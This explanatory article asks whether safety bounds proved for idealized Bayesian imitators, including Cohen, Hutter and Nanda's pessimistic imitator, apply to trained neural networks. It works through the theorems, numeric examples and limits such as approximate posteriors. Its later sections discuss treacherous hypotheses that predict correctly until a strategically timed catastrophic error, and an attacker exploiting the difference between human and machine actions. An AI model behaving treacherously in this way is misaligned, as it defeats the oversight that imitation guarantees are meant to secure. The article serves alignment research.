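# Whether guarantees for idealized Bayesian imitators transfer to trained neural networks

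## What are an ideal Bayesian imitator and a trained one?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of another agent's actions. The *demonstrator* is the person or policy whose actions the system copies. A policy is any rule that gives a probability to each available action in each situation. The *imitator* is the system, which chooses its actions by predicting what the demonstrator would do. A car that learns to steer from logs of human driving is an imitator, and so is a language model that learns to continue text people have written. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the demonstrator as one or more proficient agents, so it need not be human or a single individual.

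Part of the appeal of imitation is safety. If a trusted person would almost never do something disastrous, a faithful enough copy should almost never do it either. Theorists have proved versions of this claim, but their theorems concern an imitator that considers every hypothesis about the demonstrator and averages over all of them, which nobody can build at full scale. The imitators people run are neural networks, which come from a quite different procedure.

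### Averaging over hypotheses

A *hypothesis* is one candidate model of the demonstrator. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) counts any complete rule for assigning probabilities to observations as a hypothesis, so a hypothesis need not describe any mechanism inside the demonstrator's head. For example, the hypothesis that a coin is fair gives heads probability 0.5 whatever came before, and the hypothesis that a deck of cards is in a particular order gives the next card in that order probability 1.

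Before seeing any data, the ideal imitator gives each hypothesis a *prior weight*, and the weights sum to one. The prior weight of the correct hypothesis, w(truth), matters a great deal in the proofs. The assumption that the list contains a correct hypothesis is called *realizability*. Each time the demonstrator acts, the imitator applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescaling the weights to sum to one again. The updated weights are the *posterior*. To predict the next action, the imitator averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. This average is the *Bayes mixture*. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that poker players do something similar informally. Each hand the opponent might hold is a hypothesis, the betting so far shifts the weights, and a sensible player decides whether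 to call using the chance of winning averaged over all those hands.

Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, and the imitator has three hypotheses, which give A probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at every step. The imitator starts with equal weights on the hypotheses and then sees the demonstrator choose A twice.

| | Before any data | After one A | After two A's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
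| Weight of the 0.9 hypothesis | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Weight of the 0.5 hypothesis | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Weight of the 0.1 hypothesis | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mixture's probability that A comes next | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The last column comes from squaring the three probabilities (0.81, 0.25, 0.01) and dividing each square by their sum, 1.07. The predicted probability of A is then 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.80, which no single hypothesis gives. Every hypothesis also keeps some weight. If the demonstrator now chose B three times in a row, the weight of the 0.1 hypothesis would rise from 0.01 to 0.19, the 0.5 hypothesis would have 0.79, and the prediction for A would drop to 0.43.

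### Scoring a prediction

Probabilistic predictions are usually scored by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the actual outcome. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1 and infinite if it was 0. In the example, the mixture assigned probability 0.50 to the first A and 0.71 to the second, so its total log loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.69 + 0.34 = 1.03. The 0.9 hypothesis would have had a loss of only 0.21, so the mixture's *regret* against it is the difference, 0.82. The proofs about ideal imitators start from an upper limit on regret. This limit follows from *dominance*, the property that a mixture assigns every sequence at least w times the probability that a hypothesis of weight w assigns it.

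*KL divergence* is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another generates the data. If the 0.9 hypothesis is true, the mixture's KL divergence from the demonstrator is 0.37 per action at the start and 0.04 after two A's. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes KL divergence as the average amount of evidence an observer would collect that the actions come from one policy and not the other.

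The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If a demonstrator never chooses B and an imitator chooses B one time in a hundred, the divergence from demonstrator to imitator is only about 0.01. The divergence from imitator to demonstrator is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does something the demonstrator never does. Learning from demonstrations limits the demonstrator-to-imitator divergence, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues note that a Bayesian imitator can be relied on to be close only in this direction.

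KL divergence also shows what goes wrong without realizability. Suppose the demonstrator chooses A 70% of the time, which matches none of the three hypotheses. The 0.5 hypothesis then has an extra log loss of 0.08 per action and the 0.9 hypothesis has 0.15, so nearly all the weight eventually moves to the 0.5 hypothesis. The mixture's prediction converges to 0.50, and more observations don't correct it.

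### Solomonoff's predictor

One way to fix this is to use a longer list of hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) proposed setting prior probabilities by the length of the input that a universal Turing machine (an idealized general-purpose computer) needs to produce a sequence. In the modern version, the list contains every computable hypothesis, and each gets a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus the length, in bits, of its shortest program, so each extra bit halves the weight. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) traces this to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data and Occam's preference for the simplest. It gives the example of a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips produce it with probability 2<sup>-100</sup>, the same as any other string of that length, yet anyone who saw it would suspect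 a simple process, and the prior favours short programs in the same way. Solomonoff's predictor is the Bayes mixture over all these hypotheses.

Realizability now requires only that the demonstrator be computable, but the predictor itself is not computable. No procedure can tell in general whether a given program will halt, so a computer can only approximate the weighted sum from below, with estimates that rise toward the correct value but no way to know how close they are. To turn the predictor into an imitator, one gives it a history in which a trusted person chose the actions, then samples further actions from its predictions.

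### Training a network to imitate

The simplest way to build an imitator in practice is *behavioural cloning*. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as supervised learning, in which we collect pairs of situations and the demonstrator's actions in them, then look for the network parameters that minimise the average loss over those pairs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called *weights* (unrelated to the hypothesis weights above). Training uses gradient descent, which computes the probability the network gives to the recorded action in a recorded situation and how a small change in each weight would alter the log loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the data.

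The same two A's can be used to train a small imitator with a single weight θ, which gives A the probability p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). Training starts at θ = 0, where p = 0.50. With a step size of 1, three steps of gradient descent on the two observations take p to 0.62, 0.71 and 0.76, and more steps would move it toward 1, since p = 1 fits two A's perfectly. If training stops after three steps, the answer happens to be close to the mixture's 0.80, but it depends on where θ started and when training stopped, whereas the mixture's answer follows from the prior and the data.

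Language models are the main large-scale example. A language model reads text as a string of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. If the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action, then training on next-token prediction with log loss is behavioural cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) sets out this equivalence, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. The demonstrator is everyone whose writing is in the training data.

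Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe the target of training in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. Lowering log loss on a body of text is the same as lowering the KL divergence from that text's distribution to the model's. When many people wrote the text, its distribution is a mixture. Each passage comes from a speaker with particular beliefs and moods, and the probability of the next remark is an average over the speakers who might be talking. This has the same form as a Bayes mixture, with speakers in place of hypotheses. But a network matches this target only in the limit of representative data and fully converged training. How closely real networks behave like mixtures is an empirical question.

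A model at this stage, a *base model*, only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small Ministral base model treating an instruction as a passage to complete. Developers turn base models into assistants by further training. Typically, people rank several responses to the same prompt, a separate *reward model* learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models were reinforcement learners of this kind, with a KL penalty for diverging from a purely predictive base model. This penalty constrains a model less than training it only to imitate would, so deployed assistants are no longer pure imitators.

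Kang and colleagues compared seven open-weight base models, of 7 to 24 billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of dialogue. The base models assigned about the same probability to human replies as to their own output, while the tuned versions assigned high probability to their own output and much lower probability to human replies. The match for base models is limited evidence of fidelity, because a model that assigned equal probability to every token would also pass this test. The difference within each pair is harder to dismiss, because the two models differ only in the instruction tuning. So if a guarantee about imitation applies to any part of a modern assistant, it most likely applies to the base model.

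### Where the two kinds of imitator differ

The ideal imitator keeps a list of hypotheses, which quickly gets long. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) illustrates its learner with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, and even this toy example has about half a million hypotheses. A neural network could in principle represent a vast number of hypotheses too, one for each setting of its weights, but training ends with one setting and keeps no record of the others.

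The two also learn from evidence differently. Bayes' rule reweights every hypothesis after every observation, so a correct hypothesis with a positive prior weight can lose weight for a while but is never eliminated. Gradient descent is a local search that moves from the network's current weights toward nearby weights with lower loss, so it may never find network weights that match the demonstrator exactly, even if they exist. It also assigns nothing that plays the role of w(truth), the number on which the ideal imitator's bounds depend.

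The ideal imitator also keeps learning as long as the demonstrator supplies actions, whereas developers usually train a network, freeze its weights and deploy it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that separating training from deployment makes less sense for a system that acts, because its actions shape the situations it meets next, which may come to look nothing like the training data. A driving system that has only one car cannot start over to collect better data after a crash. In the miniature example, a weight frozen at p = 0.76 would still give A a probability of 0.76 after three B's in a row, whereas the mixture's probability fell to 0.43. A frozen language model is much less rigid, since it conditions on the text in front of it and can shift its predictions within a conversation, although its weights don't change.

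Some ideal imitators can also defer to the demonstrator. A plain Bayes mixture doesn't, but the *pessimistic imitator* of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda does when its leading hypotheses disagree, which it can detect because it keeps them separate. Before any data, the three-hypothesis mixture gives A a probability of 0.50 because its hypotheses conflict, and more observations would resolve the conflict (*epistemic* uncertainty). An imitator with all its weight on the 0.5 hypothesis would also give A 0.50. Its uncertainty would come from the demonstrator choosing at random, so more observations would not reduce it (*aleatoric* uncertainty). An ordinary network outputs 0.50 in both cases. Its probabilities always sum to one over the available actions, so it always picks one unless someone adds a separate mechanism for deferring.

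## What has been proved about the ideal imitator?

If the correct hypothesis is in a Bayes mixture, the mixture's expected extra log loss, summed over every action the demonstrator ever takes, is at most ln(1/w(truth)), where w(truth) is the prior weight on that hypothesis. The proof takes a few lines. Another result covers an imitator that acts in the world and can ask for help, but it is harder to prove and gives much looser bounds.

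### A finite total of error

Write M(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence of actions x, and P<sub>h</sub>(x) for the probability that hypothesis h gives it. The mixture's probability is the weighted sum

M(x) = Σ<sub>h</sub> w(h) · P<sub>h</sub>(x).

No term in this sum is negative, so deleting all but one of them can only lower the total, which leaves M(x) ≥ w(h) · P<sub>h</sub>(x) for every hypothesis h. This is dominance. In the three-hypothesis example, the mixture gives the sequence A, A a probability of 0.357, and the 0.9 hypothesis alone contributes 1/3 × 0.81 = 0.27 of that. (Multiplying the mixture's successive predictions, 0.50 and 0.71, also gives 0.357. Bayes' rule is the reweighting that makes the two calculations agree.)

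Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, with the correct hypothesis as h, gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P<sub>truth</sub>(x) + ln(1/w(truth)).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss and the first term on the right is that of the correct hypothesis, so the mixture's regret is at most ln(1/w(truth)). This bound holds on every sequence, including ones the demonstrator was very unlikely to produce. When the correct hypothesis has a weight of 1/3, the bound is 1.10, and the regret of 0.82 after two A's is below it.

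The step from regret to KL divergence uses the fact that logarithms turn products into sums. The log ratio between the demonstrator's probability for a sequence and the mixture's is the sum of the log ratios for the individual actions. If the demonstrator really does generate the sequence, the average log ratio at each action is, by definition, the KL divergence from demonstrator to mixture at that action. So

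Σ<sub>t</sub> E[ KL(demonstrator ‖ mixture) at step t ] ≤ ln(1/w(truth)),

and since the right side doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, the sum can run forever.

Suppose the correct hypothesis has a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, as it would under Solomonoff's prior if its shortest program were 1,000 bits long. The limit is then 1000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss in natural logarithms). On average, the mixture can be wrong by 0.1 nats or more on at most 6,931 actions, however many times the demonstrator acts. Each extra bit of program length raises the limit by about 0.69 nats.

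The logarithm in the bound comes from averaging over hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues point out in their paper on the pessimistic imitator that a predictor following only its most probable hypothesis tends to have an error bound proportional to 1/w(truth), which is about 10<sup>301</sup> for the 1,000-bit demonstrator.

The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose the demonstrator acts for a while and then hands over to the mixture, which samples its own actions. The expected losses still to come, ε, equal the KL divergence from the demonstrator's future behaviour to the mixture's. If the demonstrator would never cause some disaster, the mixture causes it with probability at most 1 − e<sup>−ε</sup>. This limit is about 1% for ε = 0.01 and almost exactly 100% for ε = 693. On average ε shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate, but the proof does not establish how many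 demonstrations are needed to make it small. A hypothesis that matches the demonstrator for a million actions and then departs from it loses no weight relative to the correct hypothesis during those million actions.

### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted a guarantee for settings without restarts, such as the driving system with only one car. Earlier theory dealt with imitators that practise on repeated episodes, each with a fresh start. Simulation can't always provide those episodes. They give the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email, because no simulation covers everything a client might want.

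Their imitator keeps the full posterior and ranks the hypotheses by weight instead of averaging over them. A hypothesis belongs to the *top set* if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer picks. The imitator plays each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. It updates its posterior only on actions that the demonstrator chose.

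With α = 0.05, the three-hypothesis imitator behaves as follows.

| Demonstrator's actions so far | Top set | Plays A | Plays B | Asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A, A | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Six A's | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

After two A's, the 0.1 hypothesis has a weight of 0.01, which is below 0.05, so it drops out. The two remaining hypotheses give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and B probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. The imitator uses the minimum for each action, so it plays A with probability 0.5, plays B with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining 0.4. The plain mixture would play A with probability 0.80.

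The rule is strictest when hypotheses are certain. If one hypothesis in the top set gives A probability 1 and another gives B probability 1, the minimum probabilities of A and B are both zero, so the imitator always asks. This happens even if one hypothesis has a thousand times the weight of the other, as long as the lighter one is still in the set.

### The five theorems

The theorems share one constant. Let |A| be the number of available actions, and let

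S = |A| · α<sup>−3</sup> · (24/w(truth) + 12).

Let θ<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the imitator asks at step t. Theorem 1 limits the asking:

E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> θ<sub>t</sub>³ ] ≤ S.

An infinite sum of this kind can be finite only if its terms approach zero, so the probability of asking goes to zero, though possibly slowly. If θ<sub>t</sub> were 1/√t, the expected number of queries would grow without limit, yet the cubes would add up to about 2.6. Cohen and colleagues can derive that the expected number of queries in the first t steps is at most S<sup>1/3</sup> · t<sup>2/3</sup>, so queries make up a shrinking share of all steps. The probability is cubed because the imitator learns only when it asks. A result about ordinary sequence prediction limits the squared disagreement among top hypotheses on the data the learner sees, and the imitator sees data only with probability θ<sub>t</sub>,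 which adds a third factor.

Theorem 2 concerns the chance that the correct hypothesis stays in the top set:

P(truth is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w(truth).

The proof tracks the quantity 1/(posterior weight of the truth), which starts at 1/w(truth). Whenever the demonstrator acts, the expected value of this quantity stays the same or falls. Because the quantity is also non-negative, its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α/w(truth). Until it does, the truth has a posterior weight above α, which is enough for membership. In the example, the chance of failure is at most 0.05 × 3 = 15%.

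Failures of this kind can be permanent. Suppose the demonstrator follows the 0.5 hypothesis. With probability 1/32, its first six choices are all A or all B. The top set then contains a single hypothesis, which is wrong, and θ drops to zero. The imitator never asks again, so it gets no more data that could correct the error. It keeps playing one action 90% of the time, although the demonstrator plays each action half the time. The remaining theorems exclude this case by assuming that the true hypothesis is always in the top set, an event the paper calls E.

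Theorem 3 is about how closely the imitator's own choices match the demonstrator's. If i<sub>t</sub>(a) is the probability that the imitator plays action a itself and d<sub>t</sub>(a) is the demonstrator's probability of it, then for α < w(truth),

E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> ( Σ<sub>a</sub> |i<sub>t</sub>(a) − d<sub>t</sub>(a)| )³ | E ] ≤ S / (1 − α/w(truth)).

This follows almost immediately from Theorem 1. When the truth is in the top set, the minimum over that set is never above the demonstrator's probability. All the gaps therefore have the same sign, and they add up to exactly the leftover probability θ<sub>t</sub>. After two A's, if the 0.9 hypothesis is correct, the gap is 0.4 on action A and zero on action B. The sum is 0.4, the probability of asking.

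Theorems 4 and 5 are about whole histories and need an extra condition, fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether an action came from the imitator or from a query. Each action then has a total probability of at most (1 + θ<sub>t</sub>) · d<sub>t</sub>(a), because the imitator plays it with probability at most d<sub>t</sub>(a) and a query produces it with probability θ<sub>t</sub> · d<sub>t</sub>(a). In the example, B has probability 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14, which is 1.4 times the demonstrator's 0.1. An action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

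Multiplying these factors over t steps leads to Theorem 4, for α < w(truth):

KL<sub>t</sub>(imitator ‖ demonstrator) ≤ S<sup>1/3</sup> · t<sup>2/3</sup> / (1 − α/w(truth))² − ln(1 − α/w(truth)),

where both distributions are conditional on E and cover the first t steps. The divergence here runs from imitator to demonstrator, the direction that a plain mixture leaves open. The bound on the total still grows with t, though the divergence per step goes to zero.

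Theorem 5 is the safety result. Take any event B that could happen within t steps, such as the loss of a client. Then

P<sub>imitator</sub>(B and E) ≤ t²S / (27 · W(z)³), with z = (t²S / P<sub>demonstrator</sub>(B))<sup>1/3</sup> / 3.

W is the Lambert W function, the inverse of x·e<sup>x</sup>, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The published statement replaces W with a slightly looser expression in logarithms. So as an event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, it also becomes less likely under the imitator, but only as fast as the cube of a logarithm. Cohen and colleagues present this as their main result. It is appealing partly because, unlike the earlier work, it doesn't need a cap on how bad B is. They argue that people routinely tolerate one-in-ten risks but keep devastating events below 1%, so an event's rarity under a careful demonstrator is some evidence of how bad it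 would be.

The theorem bounds only the probability that B and E both happen, so the imitator's total probability of B can exceed that bound by up to α/w(truth). To guarantee that the probability of a disaster stays below one in a billion, the designer needs α to be at least a billion times smaller than w(truth). S scales as 1/α³.

### Putting numbers in

The constants are large even in the three-hypothesis example, where S is 1,344,000 with two actions, α = 0.05 and w(truth) = 1/3. Theorem 4 improves on the trivial limit of about one nat per step only after a few million steps. Theorem 5 gives a bound below 1 only if P<sub>demonstrator</sub>(B) is less than e<sup>−(t²S)<sup>1/3</sup></sup>, which is about 10<sup>−48</sup> for a single step. The inequality that Theorem 5 starts from is far tighter for a single step, limiting the increase in B's probability to a factor of 2.

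Cohen and colleagues also ran their imitator on the travel-agent problem. The demonstrator sends four yes-or-no preferences to a restaurant team on behalf of one of three clients: vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a place that will look good on Instagram. For each client and preference, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A hypothesis fixes all twelve probabilities, so there are 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 hypotheses. On most steps no client needs a recommendation, and every hypothesis predicts that the demonstrator does nothing.

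A client quits once the record of recommendations is more than 100 times more likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own, so a client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time the imitator leaves it out. With α = 10<sup>−14</sup>, over 20 random seeds of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, about 1.5% of steps, and no client quit. The experiment did not compare this imitator with a plain mixture or with an imitator that never asks, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from pessimism.

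For example, at step 1,000 of one run, the leading hypothesis assigned probability 0.222 to the recommendation (no, yes, no, yes) for the second client. Others in the top set assigned it probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444, so the imitator made that recommendation with the lowest probability, 0.111. The hypothesis that assigned 0.111 had about a four-millionth of the leader's weight, still far above α.

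Theorem 1 says nothing useful about this experiment. There are 17 actions (sixteen combinations and doing nothing). The paper doesn't state the prior, but the posterior weights it prints match equal starting weights, so w(truth) is 1/531,441. Then

S = 17 × 10<sup>42</sup> × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>.

The sum it is supposed to limit can't exceed 32,768, because each of the 32,768 terms is at most 1. A different α wouldn't help much, because Theorem 2 requires α to be below w(truth), and S is still about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> at α = w(truth).

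The actual number of queries can be explained without the theorem. Each answer doubles or halves the odds between "yes a third of the time" and "yes two thirds of the time", and on average moves them a third of a bit toward the truth. Pushing the probability of a wrong hypothesis below 10<sup>−14</sup> takes about 46.5 bits, or about 140 answers per client and 420 for all three. Waiting for the slowest preference to settle raises the count slightly. In this problem, then, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α, while the theorem's bound grows with the cube of 1/α.

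Cohen and colleagues call their route to the proof circuitous and don't know whether the cubic dependence on α can be improved. Since α has to be smaller than w(truth), the bound effectively grows as 1/w(truth)<sup>4</sup>. For the 1,000-bit demonstrator, this factor is more than 10<sup>1200</sup>, compared with the mixture's 693 nats.

They suggest starting with a run of demonstrations and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This should work well when many hypotheses disagree with the truth early on, because each demonstration could then roughly double the truth's weight. But the theorem still wouldn't give a useful guarantee at this scale. If demonstrations had raised w(truth) to 0.8 and the designer accepted α = 0.1 (a failure chance of up to 12.5%), S would be 714,000, over twenty times the number of steps in the experiment.

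### Must the queries grow as 1/w(truth)?

A better proof might shrink these constants, but only to a point. Cohen announced the result in an AI Alignment Forum post, michaelcohen (2021), *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In a comment on it, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a case in which a safe imitator seems to need about 1/w(truth) queries, even if the demonstrator never acts at random.

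There are N equally weighted hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On all but one of the decisions, a single wrong hypothesis, different each time, disagrees with the others, which predict the right action. On the remaining decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the correct one disagrees. The imitator sees one hypothesis against the rest every time, so it can't tell which decision is the exception and has to ask on all of them. It therefore makes N queries, and w(truth) is 1/N.

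The case also shows why the mixture's logarithmic bound is not enough for safety. With a million hypotheses, the mixture's total log loss is exactly ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which satisfies the bound. But unless the dangerous decision comes near the end, most of that loss comes from that one decision, where the mixture almost certainly takes the catastrophic action.

Cohen accepted the conclusion, replying, "It's certainly no better than that, and the bound I prove is worse," but he disputed that a real learner would meet such a case. Each wrong hypothesis in the example makes its mistake on a different decision, so the imitator can eliminate only one at a time. He argued that if the first observation were a paragraph of English, at least half of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the true one would have predicted something else. As long as each observation removes a constant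 fraction of these hypotheses, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w(truth). The travel-agent experiment is consistent with this, since it took 487 queries when 1/w(truth) was 531,441, but its hypotheses are built from twelve independent preferences, which makes them unusually easy to eliminate.

Cohen conceded that the fast phase might end, leaving only treacherous hypotheses, which predict correctly until a strategically timed error. The number of queries would then be proportional to the ratio of their combined weight to the weight of the correct hypothesis, which he thought was tolerable. Christiano was less sure. He wrote that if a good model of a person takes a trillion bits, it wouldn't be surprising for the correct hypothesis to need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. The ratio would then be 2<sup>100</sup>, which means about 10<sup>30</sup> queries. Cohen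 guessed that the treacherous hypothesis would need more bits, because it has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for example when it generates that subroutine from a compressed description.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, sketched an algorithm that makes the dependence explicit. The version in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* has two possible actions and deterministic hypotheses. It assumes that the correct hypothesis has weight at least δ and that the malign ones have total weight at most ε. The learner considers only the hypotheses that have not yet made an error, and adds up the weight behind each action. If one action leads by more than ε, the malign hypotheses can't have decided the outcome, so the learner takes that action.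 It also acts if the hypotheses are unanimous, and otherwise it asks.

At first, each query removes about half of the remaining weight, so roughly log(1/ε) queries bring the total down to around ε. After that, each query removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so there can be at most about ε/δ further queries. With ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, this comes to around 10,000 queries, while a bound of 1/w(truth) would allow a million. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for deterministic demonstrators, and expected something like (ε/δ)² when the demonstrator acts at random. He still thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2<sup>100</sup> or more.

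Both sides agree on the worst case, but how much it matters in practice depends on a ratio of prior weights that they could only guess at. Some of the bound's looseness probably comes from the proof. Cohen said he thought the imitator could keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's, for a small margin ε, but he hadn't proved it. He put 75% on the weakness being in the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

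### The premises

The logarithmic bound for the plain mixture needs only premises 1 and 2 below, plus a demonstrator who generates the data. The pessimistic imitator's guarantees need all five premises.

1. **Realizability.** The correct model of the demonstrator is on the list, with a positive prior weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this infeasible in many real settings, since some mismatch between a computational model and a real demonstrator will always remain. They leave approximate versions to later work.

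2. **An exact posterior.** The learner applies Bayes' rule to every hypothesis after every observation. The proof of Theorem 2 depends on it, because an approximate update could let the truth's weight drift downward on average. What an approximation costs is a separate question.

3. **α below w(truth).** Otherwise Theorem 2 guarantees nothing, and Theorems 3 and 4 don't apply. The top set can never hold more than 1/α hypotheses, so with ten billion equally weighted hypotheses and α = 10<sup>−4</sup>, the truth has a one-in-a-million chance of being in it at the start. The designer has to estimate w(truth) without knowing which hypothesis is true, and the paper has no general method for this.

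4. **A demonstrator always on call.** The imitator may ask at any step, forever, and needs the demonstrator's own choice before anything else happens. Waiting must also be safe. Kosoy's sketch makes the same assumption, and she remarks that it "can and should be questioned".

5. **An environment indifferent to who acts.** This is the fairness condition of Theorems 4 and 5, and it covers the demonstrator too. A driver who takes the wheel once a month, with no warning, may not drive like the same person driving every day. Kosoy also points out that a person taking an action and a machine taking it are physically different events, which an attacker might exploit.

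## What happens to the bounds when the posterior is only approximated?

The bound for the mixture M depends only on dominance. A practical imitator replaces M with a predictor q that takes less compute. Whether q has its own bound depends on how much of M's dominance it keeps.

### Whole sequences and single steps

Suppose q gives every sequence at least c times the probability that M gives it, for some fixed c below 1. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides,

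−ln q(x) ≤ −ln M(x) + ln(1/c).

The approximation adds at most ln(1/c) to the total regret, however long the sequence gets. With c = 0.001, that is 6.9 nats. For the demonstrator whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the lifetime limit rises from 693 nats to 700, as if the program were about ten bits longer.

Engineers usually measure error one prediction at a time, though, and errors of that kind add up. If q loses ε nats per action relative to M, averaged over the demonstrator's behaviour, then after T actions

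Σ<sub>t</sub> E[ KL(demonstrator ‖ q) at step t ] ≤ ln(1/w(truth)) + εT.

With ε = 0.01, the second term overtakes the 693 nats after 69,300 actions and keeps growing. The average loss per action is still small, so q remains a good predictor, but the total loss no longer has the finite bound that the safety argument relied on. At 0.01 nats per action, the earlier upper limit on the chance of a disaster is 1% for one action, 63% for a hundred and over 99.99% for a thousand.

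The lifetime bound still holds if the approximation keeps improving fast enough. Errors of ε/t² at step t add up to about 1.64ε over all time, while the sum of errors of ε/t grows without limit, though only as the logarithm of T. A frozen network has no obvious way to keep improving like this, except to the extent that a longer context helps it predict.

### Keeping only the best hypothesis

The most drastic approximation keeps a single hypothesis. One reason to do this is that the Bayes mixture is often hard even to approximate, as *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* remarks. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, analysed two versions based on minimum description length (MDL), the principle of choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. The static version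 multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it gave to the data so far, then predicts with the highest-scoring hypothesis. They observe that training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, and then predicting with it, is roughly a search of this kind.

The dynamic version computes the best score for each possible continuation. In the three-hypothesis example, before any data, the best score for A is 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.30, from the 0.9 hypothesis, and the best score for B is also 0.30, from the 0.1 hypothesis. These scores still satisfy dominance, but they add up to 0.60, while the best score for the empty history is 0.33. They are therefore not probabilities, and the learner has to rescale them. Rescaling adds ln(0.60/0.33), or 0.59 nats, to the KL bound on this one step. Poland and Hutter prove that these additions total at most 1/w(truth) over all time, so the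 total KL divergence is at most 1/w(truth) + ln(1/w(truth)). For the static version, they instead bound the total squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, by 21/w(truth).

Without further assumptions, these bounds are tight up to constant factors. In the example that proves this, the demonstrator always chooses A, and one of N equally weighted hypotheses is correct. Each of the others predicts A at first and then switches permanently to B, each at a different step. With N = 1,000,000, the total log losses are as follows.

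| Predictor | Total log loss (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| Full mixture | 13.8 |
| Average of the ten best hypotheses | about 105,000 |
| Dynamic version | about 693,000 |
| Static version | infinite |

The second and fourth rows assume that the prior very slightly favours the hypotheses that switch sooner. The static learner then always holds the hypothesis that is about to switch, and it predicts B with certainty 999,999 times in a row. The ten-best average always contains one such hypothesis, so it gives A a probability of 0.9 and loses 0.105 nats per action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if a learner averages its n best hypotheses, picked afresh from the full posterior at every step, its total squared error is at most 6/w(truth) + 3, whatever n is. This bound is the same for ten hypotheses as for one, although keeping ten clearly helps in this example.

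The loss can be infinite even with only two hypotheses. Poland and Hutter give an example with equal weights on a fair coin, which is correct, and a coin that always lands tails. If the first toss is tails, the static learner adopts the second hypothesis and gives heads a probability of zero. The mixture gives heads a probability of 1/6 at that point, and its expected loss over all time is at most 0.69 nats.

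How much this matters depends on the hypotheses. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, every hypothesis is a coin, and the biases get closer and closer to the true value of one half. The total squared error is again of order 1/w(truth), but it is spread in tiny amounts over an enormous number of tosses, which they consider tolerable in practice. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, their companion paper, gives mild conditions on the prior under which the total error for coin-like sequences is small. These results concern independent repetitions of the same event, so they do not cover treacherous hypotheses, which predict correctly for a long time and then err.

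### A finite set of networks

A designer can also train K networks and treat them as the whole list of hypotheses. If they start with equal weights and Bayes' rule reweights them after every action, their mixture gives any sequence of actions at least 1/K of the probability that each network gives it. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds the best network's by at most ln K, which is 2.3 nats for ten networks and 6.9 for a thousand.

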